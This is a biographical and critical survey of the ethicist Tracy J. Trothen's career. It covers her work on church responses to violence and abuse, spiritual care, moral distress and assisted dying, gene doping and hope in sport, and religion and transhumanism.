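# Tracy J. Trothen: ethicist of religion, spiritual care and technology at Queen's University

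## Education, ministry and spiritual care, from 1986 to the joint appointment of 2017

Tracy J. Trothen is a Canadian theologian and professor of ethics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, where she holds a joint appointment in the School of Religion and the School of Rehabilitation Therapy. The university's page *Tracy J. Trothen* credits her with expertise in clinical spiritual care and with 11 books as author or editor. According to a profile, also titled *Tracy J. Trothen*, from AI and Faith, an interfaith network concerned with technology, she is also an ordained minister of the United Church of Canada, the country's largest Protestant denomination. Her subjects have included violence against women and child abuse in religious institutions, doping in sport, life extension and artificial intelligence.

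Theological ethics, the discipline behind all of this, is reasoning about right and wrong that draws on a religious tradition's beliefs as well as general argument. A theological ethicist may appeal to doctrine in a hospital case but must also answer the arguments a secular colleague would raise. Spiritual care is professional support, often in hospitals, for people's needs for meaning, belonging and love, whether or not they are religious. Many of its practitioners train through clinical pastoral education, in which students care for patients or clients under supervision.

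Trothen's later writing deals mostly with human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities rather than to treat illness. For example, a drug that treats anaemia by restoring a patient's red blood cells becomes an enhancement when a healthy cyclist takes it. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespan. Theologians who assess enhancement often start from the imago Dei, the Jewish and Christian teaching that God made humans in the divine image.

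### Toronto, Winnipeg and the return to Queen's

Trothen earned an honours BA in history and psychology at Queen's in 1986, a Master of Divinity, the usual degree for ministers, at Queen's Theological College in 1989, and a doctorate in theology, specialising in ethics, at Emmanuel College in the University of Toronto in 1996. Trothen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) describes the dissertation as a feminist analysis of the United Church's "evolving understanding of violence against women". Roger Hutchinson supervised it. He and Trothen had worked together on the problem since at least November 1990, when they and Vivian Harrower, who directed the Women's Interchurch Council, organised a colloquium in Toronto on how churches respond to violence against women.

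Trothen also worked during her doctoral years. From 1992 to 1997 she was a multi-faith spiritual care clinician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and in 1995 and 1996 she also served as minister of a United Church congregation, the Thorncliffe Park Pastoral Charge. The hospital probably influenced her later work more than the congregation did. She sat on its research ethics board from 1995, chaired the board's education subcommittee, and joined a steering committee on genetics. In March 1997, a month after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, she and a geneticist gave a talk at the hospital on the ethics of cloning. Her paper on fetal diagnosis followed in 1998, and a version of it appeared in 2002 in a volume of essays honouring Hutchinson. She was therefore interested in how biotechnology affects people's lives well before her first research on sport.

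After teaching for a year at Emmanuel College, Trothen went to the University of Winnipeg in 1998 as assistant professor of ethics and pastoral theology. Queen's hired her in 2002 as assistant professor of systematic theology and ethics, a post that included directing theology students' field education. She became an associate professor with tenure in 2005, headed theological studies from 2007 to 2011, and became a full professor in 2017.

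### Why a church took so long to name violence against women

Trothen's first book, *Linking Sexuality and Gender* (2003), returns to the subject of the dissertation. Trothen asks why the United Church took so long to respond to violence against women, and attributes much of the delay to what the church taught about sex.

Trothen's argument is roughly that the United Church had tended to treat some structures and roles as sacred and others as demonic. Marriage was sacred, so sex outside it was wrong and sex within it was good, more or less whatever form it took. People who judge by such a rule check whether a couple is married and have little reason to ask how the husband treats the wife. Violence at home therefore went unchallenged, she argues, and the church's wish to protect the family made it even harder to see the family as a place where women got hurt.

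Trothen traces the gradual weakening of this scheme through the church's positions on marriage, abortion, pornography and the ordination of women, and through the history of its "redemptive homes". The evidence for the earlier decades is mostly the church's official proceedings. Three case studies examine in more detail how people arrived at their positions. Two concern church reports on human sexuality, and the third draws on the minutes, memoranda, letters and other papers of a task force on the changing roles of women and men. Trothen uses these cases to make the more hopeful part of the argument, that when women took part in the church's deliberations, they challenged assumptions that had previously passed without comment.

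Reviewers mostly accepted the diagnosis. Reviewing *Linking Sexuality and Gender* for the *Toronto Journal of Theology* in 2004, Richard J. Gilmartin thought three of its explanations worth serious reflection: a moral code concerned more with sexual acts than with relationships, a habit of setting spirit against body, and too much emphasis on preserving the family. The ethicist Marilyn Legge praised the book's archival work and its "clear voice of advocacy", though Legge had co-edited the Hutchinson volume to which Trothen contributed.

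A feminist reviewer was less satisfied. Trothen opens with the Montreal massacre of 1989, in which a gunman murdered 14 women at an engineering school. The reviewer also raised the disappearance of sex workers from Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, which police were slow to acknowledge, and doubted that an analysis built on the church's own categories would help anyone understand those deaths. The church had come to describe women as victims of men, said little about race or class, and in the 1980s put prostitution in the same category as rape, which ignores the difference between selling sex and being attacked while doing so. Much of this criticism applies to the church rather than to Trothen, who concedes that the sources leave out histories "from the underside". Still, it identifies a real gap, because official proceedings record what church leaders thought much better than what the most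 vulnerable women went through.

The United Church's sexual ethics may well have delayed its response, but Canadian society in general was also slow to act. Parliament made rape within marriage a crime only in 1983. To know how much of the delay those ethics caused, one would want to compare the United Church with churches that taught something different.

### The Cornwall Inquiry and *Shattering the Illusion*

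Trothen's next large project compared religious bodies and began as a government commission. In April 2005, the province set up a public inquiry into how the justice system and other public institutions had responded to allegations of abuse of children and teenagers in Cornwall, a town in eastern Ontario. Its mandate, set out in Canada Commons' *The Cornwall Public Inquiry*, also covered community healing and reconciliation. The inquiry lasted four years and cost $53 million. Its commissioner, Normand Glaude, found systemic failures in the institutions' responses but would neither confirm nor deny long-standing rumours of a paedophile ring, as CTV News reported in *Cornwall inquiry fails to quash pedophile ring rumours*.

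CNW Telbec's press release *Cornwall Public Inquiry Establishes Research Agenda on Institutional Practices and Policies* (2006) sets out the terms of the inquiry's background research on how each kind of institution had handled such complaints. For religious institutions, the commission wanted a survey of policies and practices from 1960 to 2006, covering complaints by children and by adults about their childhoods, whether or not the accused worked for the church. It also wanted to know what happened to church personnel who reported their suspicions. The parties to the inquiry would see a draft and could cross-examine the researcher. The commission asked all its researchers to describe what institutions had done without drawing conclusions about what they should have done.

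Trothen received $34,900 for the religious survey and completed it with three co-authors in December 2007. *Shattering the Illusion* (Trothen, 2012) covers the same subject from the same starting year. According to its publisher, the book arose out of the inquiry, and the foreword summarises the inquiry's work. The survey and the book are therefore best treated as one line of research rather than as independent studies that agree. Trothen wrote the book alone, extended the account to 2009, and added a closing chapter that includes a section on future directions.

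The book covers the Roman Catholic, United, Anglican and Mennonite churches, Islam in Canada, and the Unitarians. Trothen divides the history of each of the four churches into the same three periods: 1960 to 1980, 1981 to 1991, and 1992 to 2009. These breaks make sense because commissions and journalists brought the sexual abuse of children to Canadians' attention during the 1980s, and formal church rules followed. For example, the Anglican Diocese of Toronto developed its policy on sexual misconduct in 1991 and 1992. The chapters on Islam and the Unitarians each treat 1960 to 2009 as one period. At the end, Trothen identifies the causes the institutions had in common and the differences between the institutions, and compares the policies in a summary table.

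Jonathan Anuik, a historian of education at the University of Alberta, judged in 2013 that this list of policies and procedures was the book's strongest contribution and the one most likely to last. That seems fair, though written procedures show only what an institution undertook to do with a complaint. Survivors' accounts or case files would be better evidence of how often its officials did so.

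Trothen also had first-hand experience of one of the six bodies. According to her CV, she sat on the United Church's national committee on sexual abuse from 1996 to 2004, which dealt with harassment, pastoral misconduct, assault and child abuse. This experience was useful for reading church policy, but it also meant that her chapter on the United Church covered a system she had helped to run.

### Training spiritual carers

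While writing her books, Trothen also qualified to teach the kind of work she had done at the children's hospital. The national professional body, now the Canadian Association for Spiritual Care, certified her as a specialist in clinical pastoral education in 2000 and as a supervisor-educator in 2009. She passed its peer review for recertification in 2014 and 2019. Her CV lists the certification without qualification, but Queen's University describes her as specialist and supervisor-educator "Emeritus" on the newer School of Rehabilitation Therapy page, which implies that she has since stepped back from the role. She was also a registered psychotherapist in Ontario from 2016 to 2021.

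A supervisor-educator runs the units in which students learn spiritual care by practising it. Students meet patients, then review those encounters, including what went badly, with the supervisor and fellow students. Trothen taught such units at Winnipeg and Queen's. Her later units combined online teaching with two intensive in-person sessions, so that she could supervise groups in New Brunswick and Saskatchewan while a provisional supervisor worked with the students on site. In 2018 and 2019 she mentored and assessed two supervisors running their first units.

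With a $10,000 grant from the association and a council of theological schools, Trothen and Ted Reeve also spent two years studying how students in basic units of the training developed, both in what they learned and in how they cared for people. The study led to two reports called *Listening to the Students*, in 1999 and 2000. Trothen followed them with two articles in the *Journal of Pastoral Care*, one of which raised ethical questions about the training itself. An article on women as supervisors appeared in 2005. The association gave her its research award in 2010.

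### Rehabilitation therapy and moral distress

The 2017 joint appointment gave Trothen a post in the School of Rehabilitation Therapy, part of the Faculty of Health Sciences. Until then her career had formally been in theology and religious studies, though she had been on the committee of the university's graduate programme in aging and health since 2014. She has taught the programme's required course on ethics and aging and an elective on religion, spiritual health and aging. *Tracy Trothen*, a profile from Atlantic School of Theology, a Halifax college where she has taught summer courses, describes the programme as multidisciplinary. She has also helped to supervise its doctoral students, including Todd Tran, who ran trials of mindfulness training for older adults with early cognitive decline.

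Her most sustained research with health-care colleagues concerns moral distress, which people feel when they believe they know the right action but cannot take it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the idea in 1984 in writing about nurses. In his version, which *Levels of Moral Distress among Health Care Professionals* quotes, institutional constraints make it nearly impossible for nurses to do what they know is right.

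Trothen uses a broader definition of moral distress than Jameton's. *How to respond to the 'moral distress' of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), an essay she wrote with the nursing professor Deborah Tregunno, describes it as arising when something threatens or compromises a person's core values and the person feels powerless to do what ethics requires. This definition doesn't mention an institution, so it can cover people whom Jameton's fits awkwardly, such as a daughter looking after her father at home. But the more it relies on feeling powerless, the harder it becomes to distinguish moral distress from exhaustion or grief, which call for different remedies. Tregunno and Trothen draw on what they have seen in clinical, administrative and academic work, which is good evidence that the distress exists but little evidence of how common it is.

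The most developed ethical argument in this part of her work is about medical assistance in dying (MAiD), which Canada legalised in 2016. MAiD allows a clinician to end an eligible patient's life at the patient's request, or to give the patient the means to do so. Some health workers refuse to take part on grounds of conscience. Trothen met Mary Heilman, an ethicist at St. Paul's Hospital in Saskatoon, at a convention where Trothen was speaking on moral distress. Heilman and Trothen (2019) recall in *Caring for each other through the ethical challenges of MAiD in Canada* that they soon found they were using different terms for much the same thing.

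The resulting paper, Heilman and Trothen's *Conscientious objection and moral distress* (2019), appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Bioethicists usually treat the dispute as a contest between the patient's right to a legal service and the professional's right to refuse. Heilman and Trothen object that professionals make ethical decisions within relationships with patients and colleagues, and that someone who acts against conscience carries the resulting distress into the care of the next patient. The professional's integrity is therefore partly the patient's concern. Heilman and Trothen want a system in which patients can get MAiD without causing serious moral distress to the people around them, and they think this is feasible because most Canadians care more about getting the service than about who provides it.

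That last claim is Heilman and Trothen's own estimate, and much depends on it. Where many clinicians are available, a hospital can find a willing one without leaving anyone worse off. If the only doctor in a remote town objects, the patient's access conflicts with the doctor's conscience, and pointing out that both belong to a relationship does not decide which should take priority. Heilman and Trothen also leave open the long-term effects of making objection easy or hard, and call for research on them. Easier objection could help or harm, since a refusal may relieve one nurse but leave the others with more work and more distress.

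Trothen has also taken part in research on care outside hospitals, where moral distress had received less attention. Early studies concentrated on intensive care. *Moral distress among healthcare professionals in long-term care settings*, a review that searched four databases in October 2023 with no limit on dates, included only eight articles. In 2021 Jodi Webber, then a doctoral student at Queen's, published a study with Trothen, Marcia Finlayson and Kathleen Norman of moral distress among people who provide health and social care in Ontario homes. Trothen was its senior author. The same four then examined the strain on unpaid family caregivers, whom these workers are supposed to support, in *Mitigating Caregiver Distress in South Western Ontario* (2023) and in a study of how the workers interpret policy on caregivers. For the policy study they interviewed 24 people and read 92 public documents.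 They used a constructionist design, which examines how people make sense of the rules they carry out, so the study cannot give a rate of distress for the province.

*Moral distress experienced by health care professionals who provide home-based palliative care*, an earlier Ontario study in which Trothen had no part, gives a more concrete idea of what troubles such workers. Researchers interviewed 18 providers from five home-visiting organisations and asked each to recount particular incidents. They collected 47 and sorted the triggers of distress into 11 issues under three themes: the role of informal caregivers, difficult clinical situations, and the way services were delivered. The first theme is the most relevant to Webber and Trothen's work. Hospital staff largely control what happens at the bedside, but at home the family does much of the caring, and a visiting nurse may see that a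 patient needs something the family cannot or will not provide.

Besides writing about the subject in journals, Trothen has taught it in workshops for children's mental health staff, hospital physiotherapists and a provincial health authority. According to her profile at The Conversation, she is committed to educating as many people as possible about it. For spiritual carers, she presents it in religious terms. In a 2022 workshop for the Canadian Association for Spiritual Care, titled "Moral Distress as Soul Wound", she argued that spiritual assessment should be part of the response. By then she was also applying this clinical method to chatbots.

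## The ethics of enhancing athletes, 2003 to 2022

Trothen's writing on sport began with games rather than technology. In 2002 she and Eleanor Stebner, with whom she co-edited a book series on women and religion, contributed a chapter on inclusive community to a volume about baseball and theology. She gave talks on hockey in Halifax, Kingston, Chicago and Winnipeg in 2003 and 2004. The titles listed in her CV connect hockey with women, embodiment, pleasure and violence. Theologians use "embodiment" to mean that people live, know and worship as bodies. The idea had also mattered in her book on the United Church, where the habit of setting spirit against body was part of the problem. Someone who thinks churches have undervalued the body has good reason to study sport, where people plainly enjoy their bodies.

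Canadians were already used to hearing hockey compared to a religion. Religion News Service's *Hockey as religion?* credits an early academic version of the comparison to Tom Faulkner of the University of Winnipeg, who thought the game attracted people because it offered community, belonging and common purpose. Trothen's *Hockey* (2006) builds on the comparison, arguing that sport can give its followers something close to what religions say they value, though it does not always do so, and that many people find it more attractive than what institutional religion offers. Trothen discusses embodiment and justice, play and pleasure, community, and finally hope, along with heroes and transcendence, the sense of reaching beyond ordinary life. Hope became the basis of her whole argument nine years later.

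In *Holy Acceptable Violence?* (2009), Trothen examines violence in professional Canadian hockey from a feminist perspective, including economic injustice and the treatment of athletes as commodities and sexual objects. She compares this violence with Christian theories of atonement, which explain how Christ's death reconciles people with God. Feminist theologians have long objected that some of these theories make suffering look holy, which makes it easier to tell a beaten wife to endure hers. Crowds that admire a player for taking punishment may be learning to see suffering in much the same way.

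### Gene doping and the image of God

By then Trothen had been speaking for four years about gene doping, which means altering an athlete's genes or their activity to improve performance. In May 2005 she presented papers on it in London, Ontario, to scholars of religion one day and to a society for practical ethics the next. *The future of athletic enhancement*, in the Queen's Journal, reports on a seminar, probably the one she gave at Queen's that November, and quotes from her paper.

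The method comes from gene therapy. A technician takes a virus, such as one that causes colds, removes the genes that make it harmful, inserts genes for a protein the athlete wants, and injects the result. The protein might be erythropoietin (EPO), which helps the blood carry more oxygen, or a growth factor that builds and repairs muscle. In 1998 the scientist H. Lee Sweeney showed that this could increase the muscle bulk of sedentary mice by 15 to 30 per cent, and athletes contacted him as soon as the results came out. Trothen guessed that someone was already using the technique. The International Olympic Committee and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had banned it although no cases had been recorded, and at the time only a muscle biopsy could have detected one.

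Trothen first criticized the vocabulary. "Doping" suggests steroids and cheating, while "therapy" suggests healing, so choosing either word partly settles the ethical question. What counts as a normal body can also change. If six feet becomes the normal height among elite athletes, a shorter athlete can claim to be below normal and ask for treatment.

She also worried about consent. She argued that if doping were legalised, athletes would in theory be free to refuse it but would face heavy pressure to match their rivals, despite unknown health risks. She was responding to people who favour legalisation because officials can't stop doping entirely and because it would give athletes a more equal chance. Children would be even more vulnerable, because parents could have them profiled for athletic talent and push them into intensive training before they were old enough to consent. She granted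 that profiling might also give some children more choices.

Theology becomes more prominent in "Redefining Human, Redefining Sport" (2008), whose subtitle links the imago Dei, the image of God in humans, with genetic modification, and in the 2009 article "Sport, Religion, and Genetic Modification." If that image lies in a fixed human form, rewriting an athlete's genome looks like tampering with God's work. The genome matters less if the image lies in people's capacity for relationship with God and one another, and the question becomes how a modification affects those relationships. Trothen's titles suggest the second reading. A 2011 chapter proposes "a Relational Theological Ethic" for modified athletes, and the title of a 2017 article pairs bearing the divine image with interdependence.

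Feminist ethics supports a similar conclusion. Feminist philosophers of relational autonomy reject the idea of a lone individual weighing private risks, because other people widen or narrow the choices anyone has. Trothen told athletes in the gene doping seminar that "what I do does affect other people", and she later reasoned the same way about doctors who object to assisted dying. Feminist ethicists also ask whose body set the standard of normality, which matters a good deal in sport.

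### Where Trothen finds hope

Trothen's *Winning the Race?* (2015) combines the work on hockey with the work on genes. It treats elite sport as a secular religion that has no clergy, dogma or formal institution but whose followers still pursue the sacred, chiefly through hope. Parrish (2016), in *Review of Winning the Race?*, notes that Trothen takes her definition of hope from the theologian Pamela McCarroll, who calls it "the experience of the opening of horizons of meaning and participation". McCarroll was writing about people facing death and trauma, so hope in this sense can't simply mean expecting a good outcome, and supporters may have plenty of it even when their team has no chance of winning.

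Trothen finds hope in four places. The first is winning, losing and the anticipation of either, and the second is the star athlete. The third is the perfect moment, which she connects with flow, the absorbed state that players call being "in the zone". She thinks some, but not all, experiences of flow are spiritual. The fourth is relational embodiment, roughly the experience of being a body among others, on a team or in a crowd.

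Enhancement threatens hope because much of hope depends on not knowing what will happen. If trainers and scientists could produce champions and perfect moments on demand, results would begin to look like the output of a formula, and ordinary fans would find it harder to see themselves in the athletes. Trothen calls this the "erosion of hope".

Philosophers of sport distinguish the internal goods of an activity, which people can get only by taking part in it, from external ones such as money. In *Winning the Race?*, a 2017 review for Reading Religion, Bain-Selbo, a professor of philosophy and religion, quotes Trothen's view that sport's most important internal good is its capacity to inspire hope and meaning. Her objection to a debate confined to fairness, safety and rules follows from this view. If a drug were harmless, legal and free to every competitor, nobody could object to it on grounds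 of safety or unequal access, but one could still ask whether a race between people who had taken it would be worth running or watching.

She also thinks the usual idea of fairness takes too much for granted. Her three case studies are the high-tech swimsuits that helped swimmers break records in 2008 and 2009; Oscar Pistorius, a sprinter who ran on carbon-fibre blades; and Caster Semenya, a runner whose eligibility for women's races officials questioned. Semenya's advantage, if she had one, was inborn, as were those of the swimmer Michael Phelps. Trothen thinks the debate should examine such gifts as closely as equipment and drugs.

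Trothen's *Spirituality, Sport, and Doping* (2018) focuses less on religion and more on spirituality. After asking how enhancement affects the spiritual side of sport, Trothen asks how taking that side seriously would change people's decisions about enhancement. She concludes that they would pay more attention to athletes' intentions, transcendence and values.

### Prayer and gene doping, judged two ways

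WADA may ban a substance or method that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it endangers health, or it violates what the agency calls the spirit of sport. In 2015, before a symposium at Baylor University in Texas, Trothen discussed prayer and meditation, which may meet the first criterion. She told Brumley (2015), in *Prayer could be performance enhancing. So should it be banned in sports?*, that their effects are so strong that "of course they are enhancing". She compared them with music, which US track officials had barred from races in 2007, partly because it might give runners an advantage.

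Her evidence from brain imaging was weaker than she made it sound, because a scan can show that prayer changes brain activity, but it would take timed trials to show that prayer makes anyone run faster. Even if it did, prayer would meet only one of WADA's criteria, so the rules would still allow it. Trothen was not calling for a ban. She wanted people to think about which kinds of self-improvement they consider undue, and why. If prayer improves performance and hardly anyone minds, improving performance can't be all that is wrong with doping. Queen's University asked a similar question when it announced the 2015 book, which was why caffeine and altitude tents are usually acceptable when some cold medicines are not.

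Gene doping is a harder case. WADA bans it by name, and the agency's rules hold athletes responsible for what is in their bodies, whether or not they meant to cheat. Trothen's method takes longer. She starts from the four usual approaches to enhancement and revises each one:

| Usual approach | Trothen's revision | What it adds in the case of gene doping |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights and physical harm | Relational autonomy and well-being | The pressure one modified athlete puts on the others |
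| Fair competition | Fairness, diversity and justice | Who could afford it, and which inborn advantages already count as fair |
| The internal goods of sport | Goods and the nature of sport, with hope foremost | Whether the contest would still inspire hope |
| Therapy or enhancement | A spectrum from therapy through restoration to enhancement | Athletes whose treatment leaves them somewhere in between |

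The spectrum is probably the most practical of the four revisions. Miah (2007) pointed out that once doctors use gene transfer to treat disease, some of their patients will want to compete, and he thought it inconceivable that sports authorities could exclude them merely for being genetically modified. A rule that recognises only therapy and doping handles such people badly. Trothen's 2018 book adds the case of an athlete whose parents had an embryo edited. Under a rule that ignores intention, it makes no difference that the parents chose the banned enhancement and the athlete did not.

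Trothen's approach and WADA's both count against gene doping for now. Her reasons are mainly that the risks are unknown and that athletes would be under great pressure to accept them, and these reasons could weaken as the technique becomes safer. However, legal scholars have reached much the same position without theology. *Moving Beyond 'Gene Doping'* accepts that safety justifies a total ban for now, but predicts that resistance will fade and argues that the ordinary system of punishment is poorly suited to gene doping. Brown (2019), in *Genetic Doping*, likewise ends with tentative proposals for accommodating modified athletes. Hope would affect the verdict only if gene transfer were safe and open to all.

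Trothen's answer for that case varies somewhat. In the gene doping seminar she said that even if science solved every problem of health and justice, drive and determination would still set some athletes apart. If so, races between modified athletes would probably stay uncertain and fans would probably keep hoping. She is more pessimistic in the 2015 book, and the difference seems to depend on how much of a victory the technology would explain.

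### Is sport a religion, and does it matter?

Many Christians dislike the premise. RealClearReligion's *A Theology of Sport* (2015) summarises an essay that calls sports "more than a game, less than a god" and warns against worshipping them. Nick J. Watson took a harsher view in a 2013 collection that also includes a chapter by Trothen. He argued that professional sport is largely idolatrous, according to The Gospel Coalition's *Sports and Christianity*. A reader could accept all of Trothen's observations about devoted fans and still agree with Watson that their devotion is misplaced.

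In the 2019 editorial *Sport, Spirituality, and Religion*, she replies with the weaker claim that sport need not be a religion to achieve the ends people seek in one. She cites Bain-Selbo and Gregory Sapp, who show that sport can satisfy all seven dimensions by which the scholar Ninian Smart described religions, without trying to prove that it is one. Her case against enhancement remains largely intact, because it always depended on the hope people find in sport rather than on calling sport a religion.

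The charge that a "spiritual dimension" is too vague to guide anyone is harder to answer. Trothen raises it herself in the editorial, where she asks in a heading whether everything is spiritual "Because I Say So". Bain-Selbo holds that an emotion is religious only when someone interprets it that way. Trothen suspects that some emotions may be spiritual in themselves. She relies on the psychologist Kenneth Pargament, who found that people's experiences of the sacred have at least three qualities: transcendence, boundlessness and ultimacy (the sense of touching what matters most). Strong feeling without these qualities doesn't count. The qualities give researchers something to ask athletes and fans about, but they don't give officials a threshold for deciding whether a running shoe is legal.

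A little evidence supports the link Trothen draws between sport and hope. In a study that Trothen published in the same journal issue, Terry Shoemaker interviewed 65 people in the United States about leaving conservative evangelical churches. He asked nothing about sport, yet 15 per cent, or about ten people, brought it up. The study doesn't show that enhancement erodes hope. Testing that would require questioning fans before and after a doping scandal or a change in technology.

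Michael Shafer, another theologian, agrees with Trothen about what is missing from the debate but takes a firmer position on what to allow. In *A Christian Theology of Sport and the Ethics of Doping*, Shafer (2012) found that the usual arguments over doping neglect the nature and purpose of sport. In a later book, reviewed in Reformed Journal's *Well Played* (2017), he presents athletic activity as an expression of who humans are and rejects performance-enhancing drugs on that basis.

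The star athlete is perhaps the weakest of the four places to look for hope. Trothen told the Queen's student paper that sport is not a pure meritocracy, but that the popular image of it as one gives many people hope and may be worth protecting. The 2015 book lists not knowing "how morally upright our sports stars are" among the things that keep hope alive. This view implies that an investigator who exposes a doper harms hope far more than the doper would have if nobody had caught him, which can't be what she wants.

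Reviewers were kinder to the 2015 book. Parrish called it excellent, and complained mainly that the enhancement debate comes only in the last two chapters and that the book is repetitive and has careless misprints. He answered a reader who doubted the whole premise by saying that Trothen argues at length for the religious character of sport rather than assuming it. Bain-Selbo praised the book almost without reservation in Reading Religion, but works on the same questions from similar premises, and Trothen had written an endorsement for Bain-Selbo and Sapp's book.

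In 2022 Trothen published a chapter that proposed using virtue ethics, which judges a practice by the character it forms, to assess bodily enhancement in sport. That October she returned to her main theme in "Finding Hope in Sport", a post for LSE's *Faith and Sport* series.

### From the athlete to the transhuman

"The Trans-Athlete and the Religion of Sport" (2015) appeared in a collection on religion and transhumanism that Trothen edited with Calvin Mercer. "Trans" is short for transhuman, and according to its subtitle, the chapter covers the implications of transhumanism for the spiritual dimension of sport. Athletes make a good test case because they already use science to improve their bodies, and their performance is public and timed.

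Transhumanists tend to regard the body's limits as problems to solve. In *Winning the Race?*, published the same year, Trothen concludes that people mostly long for "the overcoming of difficult challenges" and the chance to live up to their potential. A transhumanist could answer that enhanced people will set themselves harder challenges, as high jumpers raise the bar when they improve. That may well satisfy the jumpers, but Trothen is also concerned about spectators, who need to recognise the jumper as someone like themselves. If only some people can get the enhancements, people will have the same difficulty recognising each other far outside sport.

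## Work with Calvin Mercer on religion and transhumanism, 2011 to 2026

Trothen has written about human enhancement outside sport mostly with Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University. Mercer was founding chair of the American Academy of Religion's unit on human enhancement and transhumanism, which organises sessions at the scholarly society's annual meeting. According to East Carolina University's *Calvin Mercer, PhD*, he also trained in clinical psychology, practised part-time for about a decade, and wrote a study of the fundamentalist mind from a therapist's perspective. Trothen similarly combined scholarship with clinical work.

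Mercer came to transhumanism first. He gave a talk called *Transhumanism and Religion* at the academy's meeting in November 2008. By February 2009 he was chairing the academy's session on the subject and answering questions on a transhumanist mailing list. He wrote there, in *H+ & religion call for papers*, that the academy had plenty of atheists and agnostics. Trothen joined the unit's steering committee in 2011 and co-chaired the unit from 2012 to 2017. The committee is the earliest connection with Mercer recorded in her CV, which gives no date for their first work together. Their first joint book came out in late 2014. The theologian Ted Peters later credited the two with monitoring biohacking "for nearly two decades", which makes sense only if it includes their separate work.

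That first book was *Religion and Transhumanism*, dated 2015 in Trothen's CV. It has 24 authors and 452 pages, according to Queen's University, and Peters called it the most comprehensive theological response to transhumanism so far. Mercer wrote the introduction, and Trothen wrote the conclusion as well as her chapter on the trans-athlete. The editors also included contributors who were not theologians, such as the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who wrote the opening chapter, on transhumanism and the meaning of life.

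Trothen and Mercer's *Religion and Human Enhancement* (2017) has 19 chapters, with sections on common ground between transhumanism and religions, on desires and values, and on moral bioenhancement. Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave or feel more morally. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of its best-known advocates, endorsed the collection as "open, thoughtful, and stimulating", although Trothen is sceptical of such enhancement.

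### The 2021 textbook

Mercer and Trothen's *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021) is an introduction for undergraduates. It sorts enhancements into five kinds: physical, cognitive, affective, moral and spiritual. Physical enhancement includes "superlongevity", a radically longer life. Cognitive enhancement makes people think better, and affective enhancement makes them feel happier. Spiritual enhancement might use a psychedelic drug to cause an experience the user regards as an encounter with God.

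The kinds of enhancement overlap, and Mercer and Trothen treat cognitive and moral enhancement in one chapter and affective and spiritual enhancement in another. Ritalin shows why it makes sense to discuss cognitive and moral enhancement together. It helps people concentrate, which may help them reason about an ethical problem, and it also reduces impulsive aggression. Whether these effects count as cognitive or moral enhancement depends on what one thinks morality consists of.

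Three further chapters cover more speculative projects: cryonics (freezing a body or brain in the hope that future medicine can revive it), uploading a mind to a computer, and superintelligence. Uploading raises an old problem about identity. Lemke, reviewing *Religion and the Technological Future* for Catholic Books Review, explains that a perfect duplicate of a person is still only a duplicate, so an upload might not extend anyone's life. Christians face a version of the same problem when they ask what makes a resurrected person the one who died. Mercer had already written about cryonics and the resurrection of the body for a 2017 journal issue. Herzfeld (2017), in *Religion and the New Technologies*, introduces that article as a discussion of whether cryonics perverts the Christian hope.

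Mercer and Trothen divide religions into monotheistic ones, such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and karmic ones, such as Hinduism and Buddhism, which teach that a person's actions shape later lives. The division is crude but useful for comparing attitudes to longer life. A believer who expects one life followed by God's judgment may see a 500-year lifespan as an attempt to get from technology what only God can give, while one who expects many lives already has a kind of longevity and may regard the desire for more as something to overcome. Mercer and Trothen also place believers within each tradition on a scale from conservative to liberal, with conservatives generally more wary of radical enhancement.

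They usefully discuss how religion affects the wider debate. For instance, they observe that campaigners for longer life used to talk freely of "immortality" but became more measured after religious people objected, because the campaigners needed public support for research. They organise their discussion of ethics around therapy, choice and justice, and warn that new technologies may amplify existing injustice.

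Reviewers liked the book as a teaching tool. Lemke thought it was accessible to anyone and that every thinking Christian should read it. Melanie Dzugan, a doctoral student in theology who reviewed it for Reading Religion in 2024, found the ethics chapter particularly helpful. She described the tone as technologically optimistic, whereas Beth Singler, in a passage the publisher quotes, credited the authors with "a healthy scepticism".

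David Winyard, an engineer at a Christian college, wrote the harshest review, in *Book Reviews* (2022). Mercer and Trothen claim that religions will end or thrive depending on how they respond to enhancement, and Winyard saw no doctrinal argument for such a large claim. By his count, the chapter on basic concepts gives the world's major religions 18 pages, which he thought enough only for "thin and disappointing caricatures". He also called the conservative-to-liberal scale nearly tautological, since it explains resistance to enhancement by saying that some people have convictions that make them resistant. He added that conservatives sometimes drive change themselves, when they have to give up stability to keep something they value more.

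Dzugan complained of thinness too, but wanted different things added. The authors quote James Hughes, a Buddhist transhumanist, without explaining how Buddhism affects his transhumanism. They describe the beliefs of the Mormon Transhumanist Association but not what the Mormon church thinks of the group. Dzugan also worried that phrases like "if religions survive" would confirm students' suspicion that religion is out of date and mostly a matter of belief.

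Mercer and Trothen can fairly answer that they promised only a few themes that bear on enhancement, not full accounts of the religions. This is a good defence of a short textbook, but a weaker defence of the claim about religion's survival. Whether a religion survives a new technology probably depends a good deal on its institutions and daily practices, which Mercer and Trothen deliberately leave in the background.

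In 2022, the book won the International Society for Science and Religion's 2021 prize for books for professionals and educators. According to Queen's University, the society appointed the judges and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the award. Trothen became a fellow of the society in 2021.

### Who decides what "more moral" means?

Trothen has written more about moral enhancement than about the other four kinds. Her fullest argument is in Trothen (2017), *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens*. The drugs she discusses already exist, though doctors mostly prescribe them for other purposes. Serotonin seems to make people more averse to harming others. Oxytocin makes them more trusting and empathetic, but it increases altruism only towards members of their own group, so people in a nation that used it widely might become kinder to each other but more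 hostile to other nations. Electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain may increase cooperation, but it carries some risk of seizures and unforeseen changes in personality.

To judge whether moral enhancement works, we have to know what it should achieve, and philosophers disagree about that. Savulescu and his co-author Ingmar Persson want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. Hughes lists four virtues: self-control, niceness, intelligence and positivity. Thomas Douglas would increase the motivation to do good, and John Harris would improve moral reasoning without changing people's dispositions. Trothen is most persuaded by Michael Hauskeller, who thinks we first need to learn more about what doing good means.

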